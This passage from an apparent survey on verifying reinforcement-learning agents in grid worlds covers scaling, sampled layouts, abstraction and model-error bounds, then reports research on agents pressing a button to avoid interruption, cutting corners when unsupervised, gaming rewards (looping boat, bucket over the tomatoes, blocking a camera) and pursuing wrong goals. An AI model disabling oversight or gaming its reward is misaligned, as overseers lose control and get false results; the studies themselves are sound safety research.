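In the *Obstacle* task, the ordinary method ran for about 28 hours without finishing on a grid with 401 states, while the method with parts took 27 minutes. Yet the ordinary method needed only 25 minutes for a version of *Evade* with 10,368 states. This is probably because the agent in *Obstacle* perceives only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or neither, so almost all cells look the same. The number of states that look alike can therefore matter more than the total number of states.

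Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim to increase the size of environments they can handle by two orders of magnitude, but the sizes they list support a smaller factor. The largest model the ordinary method solved had 10,368 states. The largest model of known size that they solved in parts had 49,235, less than five times as many. They also solved one task whose full model was too large to build.

### A new layout in every episode

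A proof about one layout doesn't cover the others, but if the room generator can produce only a few layouts, a tester can check them all. The largest Lava Gap room has at most 1,260 combinations of layout, cell and direction. In the Lava Crossing task with one stream of lava on a 9 by 9 map, the stream can run along any of three columns or three rows, with its crossing point in any of seven places. That makes at most 42 layouts, each with 172 combinations of cell and direction, or about 7,200 combinations of all three. For a memoryless agent, checking every combination takes little time and gives an exact result for each layout.

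This stops working when objects can be anywhere. If a generator places ten lava tiles at random on the same map, avoiding the agent's starting cell and the goal, it can produce more than five billion layouts.

#### Checking a random sample

A tester can instead draw layouts at random from the generator and run the exact check on each. If 299 layouts all meet the requirement, the bound for failure-free samples gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the layouts it generates violate the requirement.

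Suppose the requirement allows a risk of 0.001 in each layout. If 1% of layouts violate it and the agent always dies in those, the overall risk is at most

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.011$$

Nearly all of this bound comes from the layouts that might be unsafe, so checking more layouts would lower it, but making the requirement stricter would hardly help.

Running one episode in each of 299 random layouts gives almost the same bound on the average risk as checking each layout exactly, with less work. The exact check is more useful if the agent will stay in one room for a long time, like a robot in a warehouse. A layout where the agent dies in 5% of episodes would pass a single test run 95% of the time, but it would always fail an exact check against a limit of 0.001.

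The sample must come from the same generator that will produce the layouts the agent faces. It must also be drawn independently of the training layouts, because an agent may have learned the right moves for those layouts without learning to avoid lava in general.

#### Checking a family of layouts together

Layouts often have much in common, and some methods use this to check many at once. *Policies Grow on Trees* (2024) describes one for a *family* of MDPs. For each member, it determines whether some policy reaches a target with at least a required probability. It does so in three steps:

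1. Look for a single policy that works for the whole family by solving a stochastic game, in which an opponent chooses which member's rules apply at each step. If the policy meets the requirement even then, it works for every member.
2. Otherwise, let the agent choose the rules instead. If the requirement is still out of reach, no member of the family can meet it.
3. If neither test gives an answer, split the family in two and repeat the steps for each half.

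In the smallest Lava Gap room, the gap can be in three places. A policy that always makes the same moves can't cross safely in all three layouts, so the first test fails. The second test fails too, because each layout has a safe path. The method then separates the layouts with two splits and finds a policy for each. But if a thousand layouts differ only in a corner the agent never needs to enter, one policy may pass the first test for all of them.

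The method always gives the correct answer and needs at most as many splits as there are MDPs. In the worst case, it saves no work compared with checking each MDP separately.

To check a trained agent, the tester needs to know how it performs in each layout, not just whether a good policy exists. Hudák and colleagues use the tool PAYNT to find the member of a family in which their controller performs worst. The worst-case value is exact for that controller and applies to the whole family. Their largest family has 12,000 members.

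They also use this check to improve training. After each round, they add the worst member to the training set and train again. In a family of 400 tasks with moving obstacles, the resulting controllers had an average worst-case score of −87, compared with −2,114 for the best earlier method. The earlier method did slightly better on the two families with the smallest models.

Agents can perform much better on familiar variants than on unfamiliar ones. In one of their experiments, they trained some agents on variants chosen randomly from the 3,200 in a drone task. The agents' networks did much better on those variants than the controllers that replaced them did on the worst variant of the family. Training on the worst variants made this gap much smaller. Unfamiliar variants explain only part of the gap, since replacing a network with a controller also lowers performance somewhat.

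To apply this method to MiniGrid, a modeler would have to make the layout part of the state. In Hudák and colleagues' model families, a given state gives the agent the same observation in every member, but in MiniGrid the agent can see the lava, so its view from a given cell depends on the layout.

### Too many states to list

#### Storing rules instead of states

*Symbolic* model checkers use decision diagrams instead of storing each state separately. These diagrams are flowcharts of simple questions that can share branches. For example, if a building has 20 doors, each either locked or unlocked, the set "at least one door is locked" contains 1,048,575 combinations, but a diagram can describe it with 20 questions, one per door. PRISM can store models this way, and the results are as exact as if it had listed every state.

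The savings depend on regular patterns. The rules of a grid world are regular because a step forward works the same way in most cells, but a neural network's action probabilities may differ in every state. The diagram for a trained agent can therefore become almost as large as the list it replaces, and the program still has to run the network on every state.

#### Merging similar states

*Abstraction* reduces the number of states by merging similar ones. Suppose an agent passes three cells beside lava and steps into it with probability 0.02 in the first, 0.05 in the second and 0.01 in the third. Its true risk is

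$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.078$$

If we merge the three cells into one, we know only that each step has a risk between 0.01 and 0.05. Assuming a risk of 0.05 at every step gives an upper bound of $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 0.143. This bound is conservative but too high to prove that the agent meets a limit of 0.10. If we separate the second cell from the other two, the bound falls to $1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 0.088, which is below the limit.

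Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to neural networks with stochastic policies. The states consist of continuous quantities such as position and speed, so there are infinitely many, and Bacci and Parker group them into regions. They use an optimization program to compute the lowest and highest probability of each action anywhere in a region, and split the region if the range is too wide. The result is an *interval MDP*, an MDP whose transition probabilities are ranges. Its worst-case failure probability is an upper bound on the agent's true failure probability.

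They tested the method on three control tasks:

| Task | Steps covered | Bounds on the failure probability | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0.0 to 0.63 | 30 to 111 |
| Follow a car without hitting it | 7 | 0.031 to 0.62 | 29 to 176 |
| Balance a pole | 6 | 0.057 | 69 to 71 |

The bounds vary because the states are grouped in different ways. For the bouncing ball, the analysis gave a bound of 0.63 in 30 minutes with rectangular regions, but with octagonal regions it proved in 33 minutes that the agent never fails. Since the 0.63 was entirely due to the grouping, a high bound is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous.

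The most serious limit is the number of steps the method can check. Bacci and Parker report that the horizons in their experiments were typically the longest they could check within three hours, while many MiniGrid episodes last 100 steps or more. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The method also assumes that the agent sees the full state, and in the experiments the only randomness came from the policy's choices. For a small grid world, listing the states is simpler and gives an exact answer.

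An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020), covers the opposite case, where the policy is deterministic and the environment is random, for example because of faulty hardware or noisy sensors. Its method computes bounds on the probability of safe operation for different starting situations and identifies regions where the agent is certain to behave correctly.

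#### Learning a smaller model

If the rules of the environment aren't written down, a program can learn a finite-state model from experience and check the model instead. The reliability of the result depends on the model's error. If the learned probabilities for each step are off by at most ε in total, the computed risk over $T$ steps can be off by up to $T\varepsilon$. An error of 0.001 per step could change the computed risk over 100 steps by up to 0.1, which is ten times the allowed risk if the limit is 0.01.

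Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, notes that researchers can measure this error, but that current estimates are conservative. The estimates also often depend on the assumption that the data always come from the same distribution or that the agent has explored every state. A learning agent violates the first assumption whenever it changes its behavior. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but has no data about the forklifts that drive there. Guarantees based on an error estimated from data are statistical and are weakest in places the agent has seldom visited.

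### Checking one decision at a time

A tester can avoid the large state space by checking only individual decisions. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the tools for this as the most mature in the field. Some give an exact yes or no for a range of inputs, while others compute conservative bounds. In the survey's comparison, the bounding tools scaled better than exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Exact checks can also take exponentially longer as networks grow.

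Some newer tools try to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe decision. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact tool took 6,352 seconds, while a statistical one covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

None of these tools can determine whether a sequence of acceptable decisions ends in lava. They are also a poor fit for MiniGrid's observations. A range around a distance reading represents sensor noise, but MiniGrid describes objects with numeric codes, and a value halfway between two codes has no meaning. In a small grid world, a tester can instead run the network on every view that can occur and get an exact answer for each decision.

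## What have grid worlds revealed about misbehaviour that the reward does not measure?

In the verification experiments described so far, the designers knew in advance what could go wrong, so they marked the lava or obstacles in the model and computed how likely the agent was to hit them. An agent can also misbehave in ways nobody has marked. It may earn a high reward by doing something its designer didn't want, or pursue the wrong goal when conditions change after training.

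### A score the agent never sees

Much of the grid-world research on these failures began with *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of small rooms from DeepMind. Each room has two scores. The agent receives the *reward* during training, while a hidden *performance function* measures how well it does what the designer wanted, including safety. In rooms with a goal, the agent earns 50 points for reaching it and loses one point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

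Leike and colleagues say a room poses a *specification problem* if the two scores differ, because the reward is wrong, and a *robustness problem* if they are the same, because the reward is right but something makes it hard to earn. They suggest giving specification problems priority. Training already encourages robustness, since a more robust agent usually earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

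They trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN), for a million steps in each room. The first five rooms below pose specification problems and the last four pose robustness problems.

| Problem | Room | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | A tile on the way to the goal stops the agent half the time, and a button disables the tile | A2C pressed the button, Rainbow didn't |
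| Side effects | A box stands in the way and can get stuck in a corner | Both ignored whether they could move the box back |
| Absent supervisor | A shortcut costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent |
| Reward gaming (boat) | A boat earns points for passing arrows on a circular track | Both moved back and forth instead of finishing the race |
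| Reward gaming (tomatoes) | The agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket over its head makes them all look watered | Both used the bucket |
| Self-modification | A flask of whisky earns 5 points but makes the agent act mostly at random | Rainbow drank it |
| Changed conditions | A bridge over lava moves by one cell after training | Both did badly |
| Adversaries | A friend, a foe or chance decides which of two boxes holds the reward | A2C did almost as well as possible, Rainbow ended up with a poor strategy against the foe |
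| Safe exploration | The agent must stay out of the water even while it learns | Both learned the route but stepped into the water more than 100 times |

Leike and colleagues don't blame the algorithms, which have no mechanism for dealing with a score they don't observe. The researchers left out the worst-performing quarter of the runs to reduce variation. If they ranked the runs by reward, this could make cheating look more common than it was, because cheating increases reward.

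### The box in the corner

In the side-effects room, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The agent can push it straight down into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a detour and push it sideways, which leaves room to push it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the rooms, gives the scores for both routes:

| Route | Reward | Hidden performance |
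|---|---|---|
| Push the box down into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Push the box sideways | 43 | 43 |

The direct route takes five steps and the detour takes seven, so an agent earns two more points of reward by taking the direct route, which permanently changes the room. The hidden score subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner.

A formula can forbid this. If the label `"stuck"` marks every state from which the agent can no longer return the box to its starting place, the requirement is

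```
P>=1 [ !"stuck" U "goal" ]
```

Whether the box could go back depends on every action the agent might take, so the model checker has to compute the label on the MDP, before fixing the policy. If the trained agent pushes the box sideways and then walks to the goal, its Markov chain contains no path on which the box returns. Computing the label on that chain would therefore wrongly count the box as stuck, even though the route is harmless.

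This requirement applies to only one box. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries a box across a room and might break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into someone on the way. They consider listing all such constraints laborious and brittle. A more general rule would require that the agent can always restore the whole room to its initial state. This would protect the vase without naming it, but would also forbid useful changes that can't be undone.

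Even the general rule works only if the model includes the vase. To keep the number of states down, modelers leave out whatever is irrelevant to the requirement, so a side effect that nobody thought of is likely to be missing from both the model and the list of formulas.

### Earning points without doing the task

The boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. If it steps on and off one tile for 100 steps, it enters that tile 50 times and earns 150 points, but loses 100 for the steps. Its net score of 50 is the same as it would earn by sailing around the track, so the reward does not favour racing.

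A requirement such as `P>=0.99 [ F<=20 "lap" ]` would reveal the problem, because the boat that goes back and forth completes a lap with probability 0. The modeler needs an extra variable to record the boat's progress around the track, but doesn't need to guess how the agent might exploit the reward, because the requirement only describes the task.

In the tomato-watering grid world, each watered tomato dries out with probability 0.03 per step. PRISM can attach the number of watered tomatoes to each state and compute the expected total under the trained policy. The bucket changes what the agent sees but doesn't water the plants, so using it can't increase this total. But if the modeler counts the tomatoes that *look* watered, as the reward does, PRISM will report that all of them are watered.

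In the supervisor's room, testing can miss behaviour that an exact check finds. The supervisor is randomly present or absent at the start of each episode, and the agent can see which. Testers who run the agent only under supervision will never see it take the shortcut. Checking a model with both starting states in PRISM reveals the difference, because a requirement has to hold in each of them.

### A bridge one cell away

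In the lava world, the agent crosses a lake of lava on a bridge. It trains in a single room, then is tested in rooms where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. MiniGrid's Dist Shift task is based on the lava world.

After training, Rainbow scored an average of −72.5 in the test rooms and A2C scored −78.5. An agent that reaches the goal scores at least −50 even if it needs all 100 steps, so both averages are lower than the score of any successful episode. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode.

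The two formal requirements already given for the MiniGrid lava rooms, a low probability of entering lava and a high probability of reaching the goal, describe exactly what the designer wants. An agent could satisfy both in the training room and still fail in the other two, so a developer has to check all three. Checking rooms this small would take seconds, but someone has to think of moving the bridge.

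Training on many positions of the bridge would also help, but Leike and colleagues ruled it out because they wanted to know how an agent copes with a change that its training didn't cover. One solution they describe is an agent that looks at the lava and reacts to it. Another is an agent that stays as far from the lava as it can during training, which leaves a margin if the lava moves.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

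*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, unlike an agent that loses its competence and bumps into walls. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning. They attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps predict its behavior, without assuming that the network stores the goal anywhere.

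The reward can be entirely correct in such cases. The failure requires a *proxy*, another goal that leads to nearly the same behavior during training but different behavior afterward. Even when a proxy exists, the agent may still learn the true goal. Koch and colleagues think the outcome depends mostly on which of the two goals the network is more inclined to learn.

#### Keys and chests

In one experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is worth collecting. The test mazes have twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless.

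In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only show what it is carrying, and spent the rest of the episode there. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A likely reason is that the agent picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which makes collecting keys an easier goal to learn.

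The reported reward is also much lower in the test mazes than in training. This is weaker evidence than the agent's behaviour, because the maximum reward depends on how many chests the agent has the keys to open, which may differ between the two kinds of maze.

A formula could catch this agent without mentioning keys. For example, it could require the agent to open every chest within 200 steps, a deadline the agent may miss if it wastes time on useless keys. Without a deadline, the agent could pass by eventually opening the last chest. As with the bridge, the check works only on mazes with many keys, so a developer who verifies the agent on mazes like those in training will find little wrong with it.

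#### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A low score in a new maze doesn't show whether the agent has the wrong goal or doesn't know what to do. Koch and colleagues tested a way to distinguish these cases on a 20 by 20 grid. They compared the explanation that a path comes from an agent heading for a particular cell with the explanation that it comes from a simple device reacting to whatever is directly in front of it.

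The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random because the starting position had changed. Scripts generated these paths, not trained agents, so the experiment shows that the method can separate clear cases. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

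### Training against the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a mouse in a maze to explain why ordinary training allows an agent to learn a proxy goal. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose it is somewhere else in one training maze out of 1,000, and the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1. The average return of a mouse that always runs to the corner is then at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse, which will fail whenever the cheese is elsewhere.

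Their remedy is to train on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of what was possible. This shortfall is the *regret* of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return. An adversary picks the mazes with the highest regret, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. If the agent is the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary always picks mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

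If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, and so also on average over any mazes it meets later. This guarantee assumes that the adversary can generate the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct in them, so it does not protect against a faulty reward like the boat's.

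Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with ordinary training on randomly generated grid worlds. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods were more robust to it, and the more advanced ones failed less often. None prevents it completely, because existing algorithms don't always find the policy that the theory requires.

Simpler variation also helps. In a platform game where the coin is normally at the far right, Koch and colleagues found that the more often the coin was placed randomly during training, the less often agents ignored it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

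Regret also improves on a method from the previous section, in which Hudák and colleagues retrain a controller on the variant where it scores worst. Suppose an agent scores 0.3 in a room where no policy could do better, and 0.4 in a room where a perfect score of 1 is possible. Their method would retrain the agent in the first room, where it has nothing to learn, while choosing the room with the highest regret would retrain it in the second, where it could score 0.6 higher. In a small grid world, a model checker can compute regret exactly by solving the MDP for the best policy's score and the Markov chain for the trained policy's score.

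### Blocking the camera

The boat cheats by repeating a simple movement. More elaborate cheating takes several steps that increase the reward only when combined. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this *multi-step reward hacking* in *MONA* and study it in the grid world Camera Dropbox, among other settings.

In one grid world, the agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and it can push both boxes in. Without discounting, this earns more reward than pushing in one box, as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

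MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive to plan such schemes. The agent maximizes only the reward for its next action, plus an approval score for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big(r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big)$$

The approval must not depend on what happens later. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. They computed the agents' policies by value iteration, where the number of rounds determines how many steps ahead the agent plans.

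An agent that planned one step ahead pushed a single box into the hole. Agents with a long enough planning horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without cheating at some horizons.

The experiment shows that a short horizon can remove this incentive when good approval is available. The approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a designer usually doesn't have. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues show by counterexample that a longer horizon doesn't always earn more reward, which is one reason they can't prove that MONA rules out every multi-step hack.

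For this room, "at most one box ever enters the hole" is a better requirement than a formula that forbids blocking the camera. It follows from the task, so writing it doesn't require foreseeing the trick, and it would also catch an agent that found another way to avoid the camera.

### Agents that accept shutdown

In DeepMind's interruption room, the shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and earns 42 points, but a tile on the way stops the agent in half of all episodes. A stopped agent keeps losing a point per step and ends with about −100, so this route averages about −29. An agent that first presses the button to disable the tile needs 12 steps and always earns 38, so disabling this off switch earns far more reward on average. A score hidden from the agent counts only episodes without an interruption, where leaving the button alone is better by 42 to 38.

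A2C pressed the button, but Rainbow didn't. Rainbow estimates how good an action would be if the agent acted as well as possible afterward. When the tile overrides its choice, Rainbow records the action that the tile forced on it, so its estimate for walking on stays high. But Rainbow's indifference to being interrupted is a matter of luck. In the whisky room, the same kind of estimate doesn't account for a drunk agent being unable to walk straight to the goal, so Rainbow drinks the whisky. A version of Rainbow with a different update rule, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, avoided the whisky.

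More recent work trains agents directly for indifference. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents in grid worlds where the agent can influence the episode's length. Their reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, appears from its name to give an agent less if it keeps choosing the same length. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores on *usefulness* and on *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible length.

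Both ideas of accepting shutdown translate into formulas, but they demand different things. For the interruption room, the requirement is `P<=0 [ F "button" ]`: the agent never touches the off switch. For neutrality between two lengths, the probability of the longer one should be close to one half:

```
P>=0.45 [ F "delayed" ]
P<=0.55 [ F "delayed" ]
```

An agent that delays its shutdown in half of all episodes is perfectly neutral about episode length, but it would fail a requirement never to delay. A developer has to choose between requiring neutrality and forbidding delay before a model checker can verify the agent. A neutrality check must also cover every action the policy might sample, because following only the most likely action can make a neutral policy appear to always choose the same episode length.

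### Looking for the requirement nobody wrote

Each of these formulas depends on someone having thought of the problem first, so some researchers let the agent look for the missing rule. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, the agent is given a description of the room and of what its actions do, but has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous. Recognizing danger when it occurs is easier than listing every danger in advance, but someone or something still has to signal it, so this approach does not cover harm that goes unnoticed.

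*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* gives models even less information. Its prompts contain the grid and the available actions, but don't describe the goal, the reward or the safety rules. The models almost always chose valid actions, so trouble with the controls can't explain their failures. A low hidden score is still hard to interpret, because a model that doesn't know what the designer wants may do harm without exploiting the reward.

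In a small grid world, a designer can also search for loopholes before training an agent. Value iteration computes a policy that maximizes the reward, and the designer can watch what it does. In Camera Dropbox, it would push a box in front of the camera, and the designer could then correct the reward or write the missing requirement. This method can miss a loophole when good and bad behavior earn the same reward. In the boat race, the computed policy might sail around the track, and the designer would not see that moving back and forth earns the same reward.

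## What does a grid-world result say about richer settings?

People verify agents in grid worlds to learn about robots, software agents and other systems that are too complex to check completely. How much they can learn depends on the kind of conclusion they draw.

### What a failure, a success and a number can establish

A single failure on a grid, however small, refutes any claim that a method is always safe. In the mazes with keys and chests, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct, so a correct reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn the right goal.

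A failure in a grid world doesn't show how often the same problem occurs in richer settings, because that depends on its cause. Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal, so a larger system is at risk if its training contains one. Other failures may be due to the small scale of the experiment. The agents that ran into lava when the bridge moved had trained in a single room, so their failure is weak evidence about an agent trained in thousands of rooms.

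A success shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold. For example, agents with a risk budget stayed within their limit in all six test environments when the shield had the correct transition probabilities.

A verified probability is the most specific result and the hardest to apply to richer settings. An accident probability of 0.01 describes one policy in one model, and it holds in a real room only to the extent that the model matches that room.

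### How model error weakens a guarantee

We can calculate how much a given model error could change the result. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over next states and $Q$ the true one, for the same state and policy. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set $A$ of next states:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

If the model has the agent slip with probability 0.1 and it really slips with probability 0.101, the distance is 0.001.

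In both the model and the real room, the agent moves forward with probability at least 0.899 and slips with probability at least 0.1. If we run the two side by side, we can therefore link their random draws so that both agents do the same thing with probability 0.899 + 0.1 = 0.999.

In general, if the distance is at most ε in every state, the linked runs stay identical for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. An accident can happen in only one of them if they have separated, so

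$$|P_{\text{true}}(\text{accident within } H) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{accident within } H)| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

With ε = 0.001 and $H$ = 100, the right-hand side is 0.095. A verified accident probability of 0.01 therefore supports only the claim that the true probability is at most about 0.105. The table gives this upper limit for other errors and time spans:

| Error per step (ε) | 20 steps | 100 steps | 600 steps |
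|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.105 | 0.461 |
| 0.01 | 0.192 | 0.644 | no useful limit |

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for every requirement that can be decided within a fixed number of steps of a run, even if the system has infinitely many states. They also prove that the bound is tight. For example, suppose the agent never falls into lava in the model, but in the real environment it does so with probability ε at every step. Over $H$ steps, the computed risk is 0 and the true risk is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$.

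A tighter limit is possible when runs tend to end early. A proof in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) adds ε only for steps in which the run is still undecided. If $N$ is the number of steps until the run ends, then

$$P_{\text{true}} \le P_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{H} P_{\text{model}}(N \ge i)$$

The sum is at most the average length of a run, which a model checker can compute. For an agent that needs 20 steps on average, the limit is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, even if the deadline is 100 steps.

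Both bounds assume that every error makes an accident more likely. A modeler who knows where the errors are can get a tighter bound by using ranges for the uncertain probabilities. In the three-by-three room with one slippery tile, a slip probability between 0.05 and 0.15 gives the straight route a risk of at most 0.15. The general bound, with ε = 0.05 over two steps, gives almost 0.20 because it also assumes an error on the dry tile.

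#### Measuring the error

If MiniGridSafe generates the model from the room's own definition, the model's error ε is 0 for that simulator unless the translator has a bug. For a physical room, someone has to measure ε. If the model treats a move as certain to succeed, 2,995 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the error for that move is below 0.001. One layout of the smallest Lava Gap room has 84 combinations of cell, direction and action, so testing them all this way would take about 252,000 trials. If a move is meant to slip with some probability, getting the same guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1.8 million trials for that move alone.

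A tester can avoid most of this work by assuming that the floor behaves the same way in every cell, but that assumption needs evidence too. The bound also requires ε to hold in every state the agent can reach. In Delgrange's warehouse, the model could be accurate along the main corridor and still omit the forklifts on the shortcut.

### What a grid leaves out

#### Perception

MiniGrid gives the agent a numeric code for each object in view, so lava and floor always have different codes. A robot has to identify what is in front of it from cameras and other sensors, and its identification mistakes count toward ε because they change what it does. Camera errors that cause one wrong action per 1,000 steps could alone account for the 0.095 above.

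The bound needs a limit on the error rate that holds in every state, not just on average. A camera that fails in fog may have a low average error rate and still be wrong at every step until the fog lifts. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks often perform poorly outside their training conditions and that attackers can mislead them with altered inputs.

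#### Continuous motion

Unlike an agent on a grid, a robot can stop with one wheel over the edge. Bian and Abate show how to build finite approximations of continuous systems to any chosen precision. Greater precision requires smaller cells, and halving their width in each dimension multiplies the number of states by 8 for a robot with a position and a heading, and by 64 for an arm with six joints.

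#### Actions and reactions missing from the model

A proof about an MDP covers only the actions in the MDP. MiniGrid has seven actions, and the program accepts no others. An agent that can write and run code has no complete list of actions, so the modeler has to assume that some barrier confines it. If the agent gets past the barrier, the proof no longer applies.

People may also change their behavior in response to the agent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them, the test result may no longer apply. A model of traffic from before the change would have the same problem.

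#### Open-ended goals

The goal in MiniGrid is usually a green square, and a label can mark it exactly. Manganaris and colleagues mention household and medical assistants, whose users can ask for almost anything. A formula for "never give harmful advice" is much harder to write, since the harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, so even a perfect model of the world would not settle what to verify.

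### Evidence from robots and other agents

The verification methods also work on tasks other than lava rooms. Importance-driven testing found unsafe states for a drone in strong wind, and COOL-MC computed how often a blood bank would run out of platelets. Both results come from models of these systems, so they show that the methods are general but don't establish that the numbers hold for a real drone or blood bank.

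Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, apply the same check to grids and continuous control tasks. They run a deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps from each starting point and compare where neighboring starts end up. If neighbors end up far apart, a dividing line runs between them, and a good policy should create such lines around obstacles. They also run the agent from many random starts. If many runs end in the same place away from the goal, the researchers restart the agent there to see whether it is stuck.

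Nasir and Zenati report that the check found critical flaws in policies that looked successful by reward alone. Their results support using the same procedure in both kinds of environment, but each policy still needs its own check. The number of starting points grows quickly with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 starting points and a six-dimensional system has a trillion.

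#### A verified safety module on a physical robot

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) moved a verified component from simulation to hardware. In their system, a large neural network interprets images and instructions, and a small one picks the action. The small network receives distance readings and a short list of numbers from the large network, all between −1 and 1. Verification covers only the small network, which has two layers of 32 units.

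The requirements are rules about obstacles and boundaries that apply at each step. They must hold for every list of numbers the large network could send, so the result doesn't depend on whether the large network represents the scene correctly. Before deployment, a verifier divides the possible inputs into a certified region, where the small network satisfies the rules, and a remainder. During operation, a shield replaces unsafe actions only in the remainder.

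The certificate is statistical. In most of the simulated tests, it gave 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. The table shows the results for simulated navigation. "Override" is the share of steps in which the shield replaced an action.

| Task | Certified inputs | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Success without and with shield | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
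| Indoor, custom network | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1%, 71.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, ready-made network | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1%, 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6%, 87.2% | 0.74% |

The researchers then put an indoor policy on a wheeled robot without retraining it. With the shield on, the robot reached its target in 11 of 18 episodes (61.1%) and never collided. With the shield off, it reached the target just as often but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%).

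The unshielded collision rate was therefore at least ten times higher than in the simulated indoor tests. The task may explain part of the difference, because the physical robot had no overhead view of the room. Still, a developer relying on the simulated rate would have badly underestimated the risk.

The shield transferred much better, probably because its rules concern only distances, which mean the same in simulation and reality as long as the sensors are accurate. If the shield had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2% chance of all five collisions occurring in the unshielded episodes. But 18 shielded episodes are too few to rule out a collision rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence.

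This is evidence for verifying single decisions, but not for carrying over the probability of a whole trajectory to richer settings. The method also can't express rules that depend on understanding the scene, such as Corsi and colleagues' example that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table.

#### Language models on a grid

The language model ended up in lava because it misread the grid and miscounted its column. Some of the trained agents whose bridge had moved also ended up in lava, because they had learned a route that no longer worked. Training on more layouts might help those agents, but the language model needs a better way to read the grid.

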